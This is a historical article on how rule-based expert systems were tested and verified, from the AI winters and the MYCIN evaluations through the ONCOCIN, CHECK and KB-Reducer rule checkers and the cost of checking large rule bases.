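# What happened to AI assurance research when earlier AI booms collapsed

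## Expert systems, assurance and the two AI winters

An expert system is a computer program that reasons with if–then rules taken from human specialists. These programs were the best-known commercial form of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, when companies used them to help approve credit, plan aircraft maintenance and configure computers for sale. People meant to act on the advice, so a research community formed to work out how to check it. Artificial intelligence has gone through two periods, known as AI winters, in which funding and interest fell sharply for several years. The second began around 1987 and destroyed most of the expert-system industry. The number of researchers checking expert systems grew for some years after the crash, but by the early 2000s they had largely dispersed.

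### How an expert system reasons

An expert system stores its rules and facts in a rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to a particular case and draws conclusions. Builders could therefore change the rules and facts without rewriting the program, and vendors could sell an inference engine with an empty rule base (a "shell") for customers to fill with their own rules.

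Suppose a computer maker wants to complete its customers' orders automatically, and its rule base holds three invented rules:

- Rule 1: IF the order includes a disk drive, THEN the machine needs a disk controller.
- Rule 2: IF the machine needs a disk controller AND the main cabinet has no free slot, THEN the machine needs an expansion cabinet.
- Rule 3: IF the machine needs an expansion cabinet, THEN add a second power supply.

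A customer orders a disk drive for a machine whose main cabinet is full. The disk drive satisfies rule 1, so the engine adds the fact that the machine needs a disk controller. That fact and the full cabinet satisfy rule 2, so the engine infers that the machine needs an expansion cabinet. Rule 3 then adds the power supply. No single rule connects disk drives with power supplies, so the engine has to apply all three in sequence to connect them.

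Working from facts to conclusions like this is called forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward, starting from a question (does this order need a second power supply?) and looking for rules and facts that would answer it.

A reader can see every chain in a set of three rules, but nobody can follow all the chains by eye in a rule base of thousands. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls that any product could handle tens of rules and a good one could handle hundreds, while thousands were a real test and few systems were that large.

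### Verification, validation and assurance

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification or has properties such as consistency, and validating it means checking that it does what its users need.

Suppose somebody adds a fourth rule to the example: IF the machine needs an expansion cabinet AND the customer chose the low-power model, THEN do not add a second power supply. For a low-power order, the rules now require the engine both to add the supply and to leave it out. Checking for contradictions like this is called verification, and anyone can do it from the rules alone, without knowing anything about computers.

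With the fourth rule removed again, the remaining three agree with one another, but the finished machine may still not work. In a comment on Software Memories, an engineer who helped to move a real configuration program into use describes filler parts that passed signals through unused slots. A machine ordered without them would not run. None of the three rules covers fillers, so unless the specification lists them, a check of the rules will find nothing wrong. The omission will be found only through validation, in which someone compares the program's orders with machines that work.

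Assurance is the wider term for all the work that gives people reason to trust a system: verification, validation, testing, certification and the argument that connects them.

### The first winter, from the late 1960s to about 1980

Accounts differ on the dates of the first winter. A common chronology, which A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021) reprints from Wikipedia, dates it from 1974 to 1980 and treats the earlier setbacks as separate episodes. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) dates it from funding cuts in the late 1960s to the 1980s, and attributes those cuts to inflated expectations and two official evaluations, one American and one British.

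The American evaluation concerned machine translation, mostly from Russian. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded about a decade of research. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee chose to judge the work by its practical benefit rather than its scientific interest. It concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

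Part of the evidence was a reading test. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When people edited the machine translations, the comprehension gap fell to 13 percent. In the earth sciences, editing narrowed the gap only from 25 percent to 23 percent.

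ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, disputes this figure after examining the committee's own appendix. The total included linguistics research that had little to do with translation. It also included large military grants with no named recipients, and much of that grant money probably paid for computer equipment. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million.

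The report's effect is also debatable. Hutchins credits it with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, but warns that its impact can be exaggerated. The Georgetown University project, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no money since 1963. Other groups continued well after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The report seems to have reinforced a decline that had already begun.

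ALPAC supported further research, and its first recommendation was for work on practical methods of evaluating translations. Reviewers at the Academy feared that the report, read in isolation, would end support for computational linguistics as well, so they had the committee's chairman, John Pierce, add a request for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field. The psychologist John Carroll ran an experiment in rating translations for the committee. Its method of measurement outlasted many of the projects it had counted against, and according to Hutchins the experiment greatly influenced later evaluations.

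In Britain, the evaluation rested on one outsider, James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics with no background in AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted his help in deciding grant requests for AI, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill wrote his *Lighthill Report* (1972) after two months of reading and of talking and writing to researchers. The Council published the text in 1973 with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

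According to Toosi and colleagues, both governments then reduced support for AI in universities. (Toosi and colleagues also describe the two reports as aimed mainly at neural networks, which is wrong for ALPAC.) The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the American military, began to ask for timelines and concrete deliverables. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits DARPA with the bulk of American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, so its attitude mattered more than any other funder's.

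So evaluations helped to end funding in both countries. The cuts did little harm to assurance research because almost none existed. In the early 1970s expert systems were still a handful of university projects, and no company depended on a rule base.

### The boom of the 1980s

Expert systems revived funding for AI. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme to build computers for reasoning with knowledge. The United States responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme to combine faster chips, new computer designs and AI software in military applications. That same year, Britain launched the Alvey programme, a joint effort by government, industry and universities.

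The sums are uncertain. War on the Rocks puts spending on Strategic Computing at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Toosi and colleagues put Japan's ten-year investment at more than $1.3 billion, but they say it was for "intelligent systems", which may well cover more than the Fifth Generation project.

Estimates of the commercial market conflict more seriously. Toosi and colleagues write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the late 1980s. The analyst at Software Memories recalls that the expert-system business never became very large and that its vendors did not prosper much. Both can be right, since the larger figure includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. Anyone who quotes "billions" for expert systems alone is therefore probably overstating the size of the market that collapsed.

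### The second winter, about 1987 to 1993

The market for specialized AI hardware collapsed early. Most American AI software was written in the programming language Lisp, and several firms sold workstations built for it. By the later 1980s, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough, and they were cheaper and more versatile. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* traces the same change among DARPA's own contractors.

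Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, once employed more than 1,000 people. In 1988 it laid off 225 of its remaining 640 workers. It had lost $24.8 million in nine months on revenue of $65.2 million, according to Los Angeles Times figures repeated in KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*.

The turn at DARPA came when Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the agency's computing office in September 1987. According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland's (2002) history of the programme, Schwartz thought AI possible in principle, but he held that its current methods did not scale up to large problems and that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming in narrow areas. He believed more money would not supply the missing ideas, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He gave the companies building DARPA's general-purpose expert-system tools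 fifteen minutes or less each to justify their funding, then told them to expect no funding beyond their current contracts.

Roland gives the budgets:

| DARPA budget line | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | $47 million (1987) | under $31 million (1989) | at least 34% |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million (1988) | $3 million (1990) | 42% |
| Strategic Computing as a whole | $132 million (1988) | under $100 million (1990) | at least 24% |

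AI funding continued despite these deep cuts. Roland's findings don't fit the Wikipedia chronology, which lists a "cancellation of new spending on AI" by Strategic Computing in 1988. Schwartz opened new lines of work in neural networks, machine learning and computational logic, the last of which included benchmarks for measuring progress in AI. As the total budget shrank, areas with measurable progress did better than those without it. Schwartz increased the budget for speech recognition, where researchers were making headway on standard benchmark tests. His superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

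Individual research groups were often hurt more by who left than by how much funding they lost. IntelliCorp, one of DARPA's two main contractors for expert-system tools, lost its research leader, Richard Fikes, in October 1987, when he moved to Stanford for steadier funding. Roland reports that the researchers who stayed each worked on their own part of the problem, and nobody connected the parts. The other contractor, Teknowledge, merged with another firm in 1989, and the combined company was delisted from the stock market in 1993 for lack of trading.

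Strategic Computing faded out without an announcement. DARPA published no annual report on it after 1988, and from 1990 a new high-performance computing programme took its place in the agency's dealings with Congress. The Alvey programme had wound down by then, and the Fifth Generation project ended on schedule in 1992. According to KubeDojo, the Fifth Generation project's final proceedings presented research prototypes, but they are not enough to establish whether the project changed commercial computing.

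### Why the pioneers think expert systems declined

In May 2018 the Computer History Museum in California brought together founders and researchers from the expert-system companies and asked them what had gone wrong. The museum's transcript, *AI* (2018), records at least four rival explanations.

Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, argued that the demand had never existed. He pointed out that vendors of large and small tools faded at about the same time, so the failings of any one type of company could not be the cause. Doug Lenat and Peter Friedland, who had both worked in the industry, rejected his argument outright. Lenat blamed tools that were too hard to use. He said customers would buy a sophisticated product and switch off its advanced features because they did not understand them.

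Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who co-founded IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, said the head of Fujitsu's laboratories had told him that "it's too hard to get the knowledge". Feigenbaum also thought the companies had attracted second-rate managers. Brad Allen of Inference Corporation said federal money had misled the vendors. His company was taking in a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped, but the buyers were early adopters who explored the technology, then found it too expensive or decided to do the work themselves.

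The participants disagreed about whether government funding had fallen. Asked whether it fell once Japan stopped looking like a threat, Feigenbaum answered "Not at all" and said that DARPA had used the Japanese project as an excuse to continue a long-standing AI programme. Roland's budget figures show that DARPA's funding did fall, both for expert systems and for AI and robotics as a whole, whatever part Japan played.

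Nobody at the session blamed wrong answers or poor testing. Feigenbaum came closest when he described trying to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group to Shell's main computers. The managers of those computers feared for their jobs if anything failed, and they refused to install Lisp at all. Better assurance might have helped a little, but the managers objected more to the platform than to the software's rules. The session is limited evidence, because the speakers had sold the technology and were recalling events thirty years later in a discussion of business failure. Still, their testimony doesn't support the idea that expert systems declined because nobody could show that they were correct.

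### What it cost to keep XCON running

Maintenance was discussed, and there are figures on it. XCON, also known as R1, was the most famous industrial expert system. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders into complete, working computer configurations, after failing to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

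DEC's products kept changing, so the rules had to change too. According to a 1988 analysis summarised by KubeDojo, there were more than 6,200 rules drawing on a database of about 20,000 parts, and about half the rules were expected to change every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that the upkeep cost DEC $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, or nearly $900 per changed rule.

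Individual changes were hard because rules interact. According to the engineer commenting on Software Memories, in the early days John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wrote XCON, would learn some new rules from a specialist and add them, and the program would go into an endless loop. He would spend hours debugging it before the next loop appeared. The developers added a counter to force rules to run in a fixed sequence, which defeated much of the purpose of using rules. DEC eventually created a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier.

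XCON was worth the expense to DEC by either of two estimates. Middlesex University reports savings of $25 million a year, and maintenance cost about a ninth of that. Toosi and colleagues measure extra revenue instead and credit the system with $40 million over nearly four years. That is much less per year, and maintenance cost more than a quarter of it. A company with a smaller problem and rules that changed as often might not have come out ahead. The analyst at Software Memories lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the main technical reasons the industry failed. Assurance research could offer such a company a cheaper and more reliable way to check changed rules.

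### Rules under other names

Rule-based programs outlived the companies that sold them. Harmon told the Computer History Museum that old expert-system vendors spent the 1990s looking for a new market and found it in "business rules", which are a company's written procedures put into if–then form and run by an inference engine. The main customers were banks and government bodies. He said Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules. The work was easier than building an expert system because the procedures were already in rulebooks, so nobody had to interview specialists to learn them.

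Other uses were less visible. Feigenbaum recalled that staff from the database company Oracle attended one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and decided, by the afternoon coffee break, that they could build the same thing into their own product. The approach also continued in tax-preparation software and in the checks that flag suspicious card payments. Neuron Data, one of the later shell vendors, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac.

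## The first tests and the first rule checker, 1975–1985

Before 1982, people usually tested an expert system by running cases through it and judging the output. Few systems reached a formal trial. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, was one of them. Its builders tried three times in the 1970s to measure how good its advice was, and their difficulties help explain why researchers turned to programs that look for faults in the rules.

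### Asking specialists to judge MYCIN

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the bloodstream) through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever something went wrong. The doctors on the project liked its performance, but *The Problem of Evaluation*, the team's own history of the tests, records a shared worry that such praise was only anecdotal. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, therefore asked five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford to review its advice on 15 cases. Their approval rating was just under 75 percent.

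The team had wanted at least 90 percent approval before doctors used the program on patients. The reviewers had worked from printouts of MYCIN's questions and complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients. They also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a human colleague. For a second study, the team refined the rules, supplied the patients' charts and recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford. Some took more than a year to return the forms, despite a small fee. Approval was again about 75 percent. One reviewer objected that the computer lacked an "adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

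Nobody could tell whether 75 percent was a poor score, because nobody had given human specialists the same test. The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, did so. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten past meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. The cases were deliberately hard and had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. MYCIN received a written summary of each case, as did five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions per case.

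Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each specialist chose a treatment for the case, then marked every prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The scores below count both equivalents and alternatives as acceptable.

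| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases where a treatable pathogen went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
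| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all do equally well (p < 0.01), but it doesn't show that MYCIN beat the faculty. The student's low score may account for much of the variation. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN's choices compared favourably with those of the Stanford specialists, which seems about right. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs.

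### Which standard, and how many cases

These early tests raised the questions of what standard to judge an expert system against and what makes a set of test cases adequate. More than a decade later, Preece's survey *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* identified both questions as still unsettled.

The meningitis study judged prescriptions by whether they covered the pathogen and by whether the evaluators accepted them, and the two standards produced different rankings. Faculty 5 covered the pathogen in every case, but the evaluators accepted only 42.5 percent of that doctor's prescriptions. They accepted 62.5 percent of Faculty 1's, although Faculty 1 missed a pathogen. Judging by coverage alone favors doctors who prescribe more drugs. The hospital's doctors never missed a pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or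 none would have been enough.

Patient outcomes are no better a standard, since some patients die on the best available treatment and others recover on the wrong one. The MYCIN team chose expert opinion as its standard and accepted that MYCIN would count as correct whenever it agreed with the experts, even if both were wrong.

The experts, however, often disagreed with one another. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports the results. On average, two evaluators agreed 59.1 percent of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The evaluators accepted the prescription in 428 of their 800 judgments, and two people accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators gave the same verdict.

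Some evaluators contradicted themselves. In 15 of the 800 judgments, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to the one they had recommended, and in another 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical treatments. Part of this probably came from differences in dose, which the evaluators were told to ignore. Letsinger also checked whether the wider disagreement among evaluators came from a few odd cases, differences in strictness or rival schools of thought. The team could have corrected for any of these, but none explained much of the disagreement.

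The 90 percent target was probably out of reach for anyone. Letsinger scored each evaluator's own treatments against the other evaluators' opinions, and the average was 69.9 percent. Even that may be too high, because the evaluators could have looked at the ten prescriptions before committing to a treatment.

Yu and colleagues call their small sample the study's main limitation. They stopped at ten cases because the evaluators had to work through every case and rate a hundred prescriptions. MYCIN covered every treatable pathogen in those cases, but a program that failed on a quarter of all patients would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of getting through ten random cases without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 cases without a failure.

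The team also chose hard cases rather than random ones, because a run of ordinary admissions might not have tested anybody. That was reasonable, but it means the scores can't be read as rates for ordinary patients. Yu and colleagues add that MYCIN had done well on several hundred other cases, though they do not report a blind comparison with doctors on those.

A test result also applies only to the rules as they stood when they were tested. New rules can interact with old ones and spoil answers that used to be right. The MYCIN team therefore kept a library of old cases and reran them after every change. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it detects only errors that affect the cases in the library.

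### The ONCOCIN rule checker

Another Stanford group was building ONCOCIN, an expert system to advise doctors on patients receiving experimental cancer treatments. Its difficulty was more basic, because the program might not be able to run even simple test cases until most of its rules were in place. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that could still check the rules, without patients, a panel of specialists or a working inference engine. According to Preece, researchers generally believe it was the first verification tool for expert systems.

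An earlier Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, had helped experts trace a wrong MYCIN diagnosis back to the rules responsible, but only after somebody had noticed the error. The new checker examined the form of the rules. ONCOCIN's rules suited this approach because they treated every value as certain, whereas MYCIN's rules attached weights to their conclusions. ONCOCIN's inference engine also stopped trying rules for a value once one rule had set it.

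The checker first groups the rules by what they conclude, so that all the rules for the dose of one drug in one drug combination go together. Within each group, it collects every condition the rules use and lists all possible combinations of their values. It then finds which rules succeed for each combination of values and compares their conclusions.

A small invented group shows the method. Five rules set the dose of a drug:

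- Rule A: IF the blood count is normal AND kidney function is reduced, THEN give the full dose.
- Rule B: IF the blood count is normal, THEN give the full dose.
- Rule C: IF kidney function is poor, THEN give no dose.
- Rule D: IF the blood count is low AND kidney function is good, THEN give half the dose.
- Rule E: IF kidney function is good AND the blood count is low, THEN give half the dose.

There are two conditions. Blood count has two values and kidney function has three, which makes six combinations.

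| | Blood count | Kidney function | Rules that succeed | Dose | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | good | B | full | |
| 2 | normal | reduced | A, B | full, full | A subsumed by B |
| 3 | normal | poor | B, C | full, none | conflict |
| 4 | low | good | D, E | half, half | redundant |
| 5 | low | reduced | | | missing rule |
| 6 | low | poor | C | none | |

In combination 3, two rules give different doses. Since ONCOCIN's engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, the patient's dose would depend on which rule the engine tried first. Rules D and E are the same rule with its conditions swapped. Rule B subsumes rule A, which reaches the same conclusion but has an extra condition, so B succeeds whenever A does. In combination 5, no rule gives a dose.

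Rule A was probably meant to prescribe a lower dose, since nobody would write a special rule for reduced kidney function only to prescribe the usual one. The checker can't infer this, but its flag would lead an oncologist to the mistake. If the half dose in rules D and E should be a quarter, however, the table shows only that the two rules agree, and finding the error takes validation.

Suwa and colleagues' published example uses a real group of seven rules for the drug cytoxan. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to check whether this had caused errors. The rules used three conditions with two values each, which gave eight combinations. The checker found one conflict, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule. The conflict involved patients whose blood counts warranted a smaller dose and who were in a later cycle of chemotherapy that was their first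 since significant radiation. One rule reduced their dose because of the blood count, and the other did not.

For a missing rule, the program could write out the conditions in English and leave the conclusion blank for the expert to fill in. Suwa and colleagues report that it suggested rules the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly where somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or drug combination. The oncologists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. These reports come from the program's builders, who gave no counts.

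The tables also grow quickly. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. Grouping kept ONCOCIN's tables small because each covered one value for one drug in one treatment, but not every rule base can be divided this way. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) mention two of their own rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules set the same value and would all go in one table.

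### The four types of anomaly

Later researchers called the patterns that such programs look for anomalies. Preece and colleagues sort them into four types, and treat subsumption as a form of redundancy:

- Redundancy: removing the rule would not change the system's final conclusions for any possible set of inputs. Given "IF a person is a professor, THEN the person is on the faculty", the rule "IF a person is a professor AND has tenure, THEN the person is on the faculty" adds nothing.
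- Conflict (Preece and colleagues call it ambivalence): some possible set of inputs leads to conclusions that cannot all hold. One example is "IF a person takes a graduate course, THEN the person is a graduate student" alongside "IF a person takes an undergraduate course, THEN the person is an undergraduate". Someone who takes one of each becomes both.
- Circularity: the rules can lead back to where they started, as in "IF a person has a degree, THEN the person is a graduate" and "IF a person is a graduate, THEN the person has a degree".
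- A missing case (deficiency): some possible set of inputs leads to no final conclusion. "IF the size is small, THEN the cost is low" and "IF the size is large, THEN the cost is high" leave out medium.

An anomaly may be harmless or even deliberate. In the cytoxan group, rule 76 gives a different dose from rule 80 in the same situation, but rule 76 is a default, which the engine tries only when every ordinary rule has failed. The checker had to account for defaults to avoid reporting a false conflict. Circular rules, which infer two facts from each other, can also be useful if the user can supply either fact and the engine detects loops.

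Suwa and colleagues point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of their paper, that some combinations in a table describe patients who don't exist, such as pregnant men or alcoholic infants, so a missing rule for them does not matter. When the team discussed why one such combination in ONCOCIN made no sense, they realised that several separate yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition.

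The effect of a redundant rule depends on the inference engine. If the engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, as ONCOCIN's does, a duplicate does no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. If the system adds up weighted evidence, as MYCIN did, a duplicate counts the same evidence twice. But an expert might deliberately write a narrower version of a rule to add a little weight when an extra condition holds.

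Conflict between rules is not always an error, although Suwa and colleagues thought it was the one inconsistency that was certain to be. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) note in *Expert system verification and validation* that some expert-system shells allow conflicting rules as a way of offering several conclusions. They describe anomaly detection as a heuristic, because the anomalies it finds may not be errors and a rule base may contain errors that match no known anomaly. A checker can therefore list suspicious places, but someone who knows the subject has to review them.

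### What CHECK added, and the faults it missed

The aerospace company Lockheed adopted the idea for its own expert-system shell. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes a program named CHECK that looked for the same anomalies as the ONCOCIN checker and several more.

The most important addition was a check for circular rules. CHECK also looked for dead ends, conditions that no rule or user answer can satisfy, so the rule containing them never runs. It reported unreachable conclusions, which no other rule uses and which are not among the answers the system is supposed to give. A spelling mistake can cause one. If a rule concludes that someone is a "profesor", the rules about professors will never use that conclusion. CHECK also charted which rules depended on which. By 1987, in *Checking a Knowledge-Based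 System for Consistency and Completeness*, the same team had added checks for unnecessary conditions and for values outside the permitted range.

According to Preece and colleagues, CHECK compared every rule with every other and stored the results in three tables. One table recorded whether two rules' conditions were the same, different or contradictory, or whether one set was a subset of the other. Another did the same for their conclusions. Two rules with the same conditions and the same conclusion were redundant. The third table recorded where one rule's conclusion supplied another rule's condition, and CHECK searched those links for loops.

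A rule base of *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. XCON, DEC's program for configuring computers, had 6,200 rules, which make about 19 million pairs. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations of conditions in ONCOCIN, but comparing complicated rules still takes time.

CHECK was weaker than its predecessor in one respect, because it detected missing rules only by looking for values that no rule mentioned. In the invented dose rules, every value of blood count and kidney function appears in at least one rule, so CHECK would have reported nothing missing, even though a patient with a low blood count and reduced kidney function gets no dose. It would also have missed the conflict between rules B and C, whose conditions have nothing in common. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had analysed a wide variety of rule bases with CHECK, but Preece and colleagues found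 no published examples of its use on a real rule base.

More fundamentally, comparing rules in pairs can miss contradictions that appear only when an inference engine applies rules in chains. In the computer maker's rules, a disk drive requires a controller, a controller in a full cabinet requires an expansion cabinet, and an expansion cabinet requires a second power supply. Somebody might then add this rule: IF the order includes a disk drive AND the main cabinet has no free slot, THEN do not add a second power supply. For any such order, the three older rules together require the second power supply and the new rule forbids it.

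CHECK would compare the new rule with each of the others and find only one with an opposite conclusion, the rule about expansion cabinets. That rule's single condition, the need for an expansion cabinet, does not appear in the new rule, so CHECK would treat the two sets of conditions as different and report no conflict. To find the fault, a program has to use two further rules to infer that a disk drive and a full cabinet always create the need for an expansion cabinet. CHECK had recorded the links between these rules in its third table, but it did not use them to look for conflicts.

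Redundancy can hide in the same way. If the new rule had called for the second power supply instead of forbidding it, it would have been a shortcut to a conclusion that the other three rules already reach. Builders sometimes add such shortcuts for speed, but if someone later changes the longer chain without knowing about the shortcut, the old conclusion keeps appearing. Preece and colleagues find that the ONCOCIN checker did not follow chains either. In *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, Ginsberg (1988) presented a tool that did, and acknowledged that any method guaranteed to find every contradiction and redundancy needs an impractical amount of computing in the worst case.

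## How the checking tools of 1986–1993 worked

A program can find a contradiction that arises through a chain of rules by working out which inputs lead to each conclusion, then looking for inputs that lead to two opposite conclusions. Three tools of this period worked this way. Allen Ginsberg wrote KB-Reducer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Lockheed built EVA as the successor to CHECK, and a group at Concordia University in Montreal developed COVER.

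### KB-Reducer

Ginsberg wrote KB-Reducer for developers but also saw it as a first step towards letting users at distant sites in a nationwide network of expert systems change their own rules safely. The program works with environments, which are sets of inputs from which a given conclusion follows. It keeps only the minimal ones, which would no longer yield the conclusion if any input were removed. The complete list of minimal environments for a conclusion is called its label. Ginsberg adapted the idea from Johan de Kleer's work on programs that record the assumptions behind each of their conclusions.

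Preece illustrates the method with four rules written in letters. An invented meaning makes them easier to follow. Suppose a shop is deciding whether to accept an order:

- Rule 1 (*a* or *b* → *p*): IF the customer has paid OR has a credit account, THEN the shop accepts the order.
- Rule 2 (*c* → *q*): IF the item is in stock, THEN the warehouse can pack it.
- Rule 3 (*p* and *q* → *r*): IF the shop accepts the order AND the warehouse can pack the item, THEN the order ships today.
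- Rule 4 (not *r* and *d* → not *p*): IF the order does not ship today AND the customer needs it this week, THEN the shop does not accept the order.

KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels, so that each rule comes after the rules it depends on. Rules 1 and 2 use only inputs, so they go on level 0. Rule 3 needs *p* and *q*, which come from level 0, so it goes on level 1. Rule 4 depends on *r* failing, and the program can't determine when *r* fails until it has found every way of reaching *r*, so rule 4 goes on level 2. Circular rules can't be assigned a level. The program detects them at this stage, and somebody has to break the circle before the program can look for conflicts or redundancy.

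It then works upward from level 0 and builds the labels:

| Conclusion | Minimal environments |
|---|---|
| *p* (accept) | {*a*}, {*b*} |
| *q* (can pack) | {*c*} |
| *r* (ships today) | {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*} |
| not *r* | {not *a*, not *b*}, {not *c*} |
| not *p* (do not accept) | {not *a*, not *b*, *d*}, {not *c*, *d*} |

The label for *r* combines each environment for *p* with the one for *q*. There are two environments for not *r*, because an order fails to ship today if the item is out of stock, or if the customer has not paid and has no credit account. Rule 4 adds *d* to both. The program treats any missing input as false.

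The last step is to compare the labels of opposite conclusions. *p* has two environments and not *p* has two, which makes four pairs. The environment {not *a*, not *b*, *d*} can't occur together with {*a*} or {*b*}, but {not *c*, *d*} can occur together with either.

Suppose the customer has paid (*a* is true) and needs the item this week (*d* is true), but it is out of stock (*c* is false). Rule 1 accepts the order. Rule 2 doesn't run, so rule 3 doesn't either, and the order will not ship today. Rule 4 then refuses the order that rule 1 accepted. CHECK would have found nothing wrong, because rules 1 and 4 have no conditions in common.

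KB-Reducer reports this as a potential contradiction because it depends on a combination of inputs that no single environment contains. If the shop's website never lets anyone order an out-of-stock item, the combination can't arise. The developer can declare it impossible, and the program will stop reporting the contradiction. The warning is stronger when one environment contains the other, as {*a*, *d*} contains {*a*}, because the rules already cover a case in which both conclusions follow.

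KB-Reducer also uses the labels to find redundant rules. It records which rules contributed each environment, and any rule that is the only source of some environment is necessary. It lists the others as redundant, but a developer can't delete them all. Given *p* → *q*, *q* → *r* and *p* → *r*, the second and third rules both supply the same environment for *r*, so the program lists both, although a developer can delete only one of them. In the procedure that Ginsberg first published, the results depended on the order in which the program computed the labels, a flaw he later corrected.

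This analysis assumes that the inference engine receives its inputs at the start, runs every rule whose conditions hold and never withdraws a conclusion. Some engines worked differently. ONCOCIN's, for example, did not run every rule. According to Preece, the analysis is still useful when an engine departs somewhat from these assumptions.

### The cost of following every chain

An environment can contain an input as true, contain it as false or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow up to 3ⁿ environments, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg argued that this worst case would rarely occur, because the rules would have to distinguish between all those combinations. Preece and colleagues estimated that this would take several million rules for 25 inputs, far more than anyone had written by hand.

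KB-Reducer checked a real rule base of 570 rules by generating 35,000 environments, about 60 per rule. This took ten hours of processor time on a Lisp workstation, which was acceptable for a program that could run overnight.

Boeing had more trouble. It worked with Ginsberg on a second version, which handled rules with variables, and then wrote a third for rules containing equations. *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations* (Williamson and Dahl, 1993) reports that the third version checked one rule base of 123 rules in just over five minutes and another of 156 rules in about 120 hours. The larger rule base had 27 percent more rules but took roughly 1,400 times as long. Checking time therefore depends much more on how the rules connect than on how many there are.

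For most of the rule bases that Williamson and Dahl tried, the program never finished computing labels. They found two ways to get partial results. An analyst could interrupt the program and have it check the labels it had completed, which covered roughly two-thirds of the rules in the cases that had stalled. Or the analyst could extract only the rules needed to determine a few chosen values and check those completely. Both methods can miss contradictions involving the rules left unchecked.

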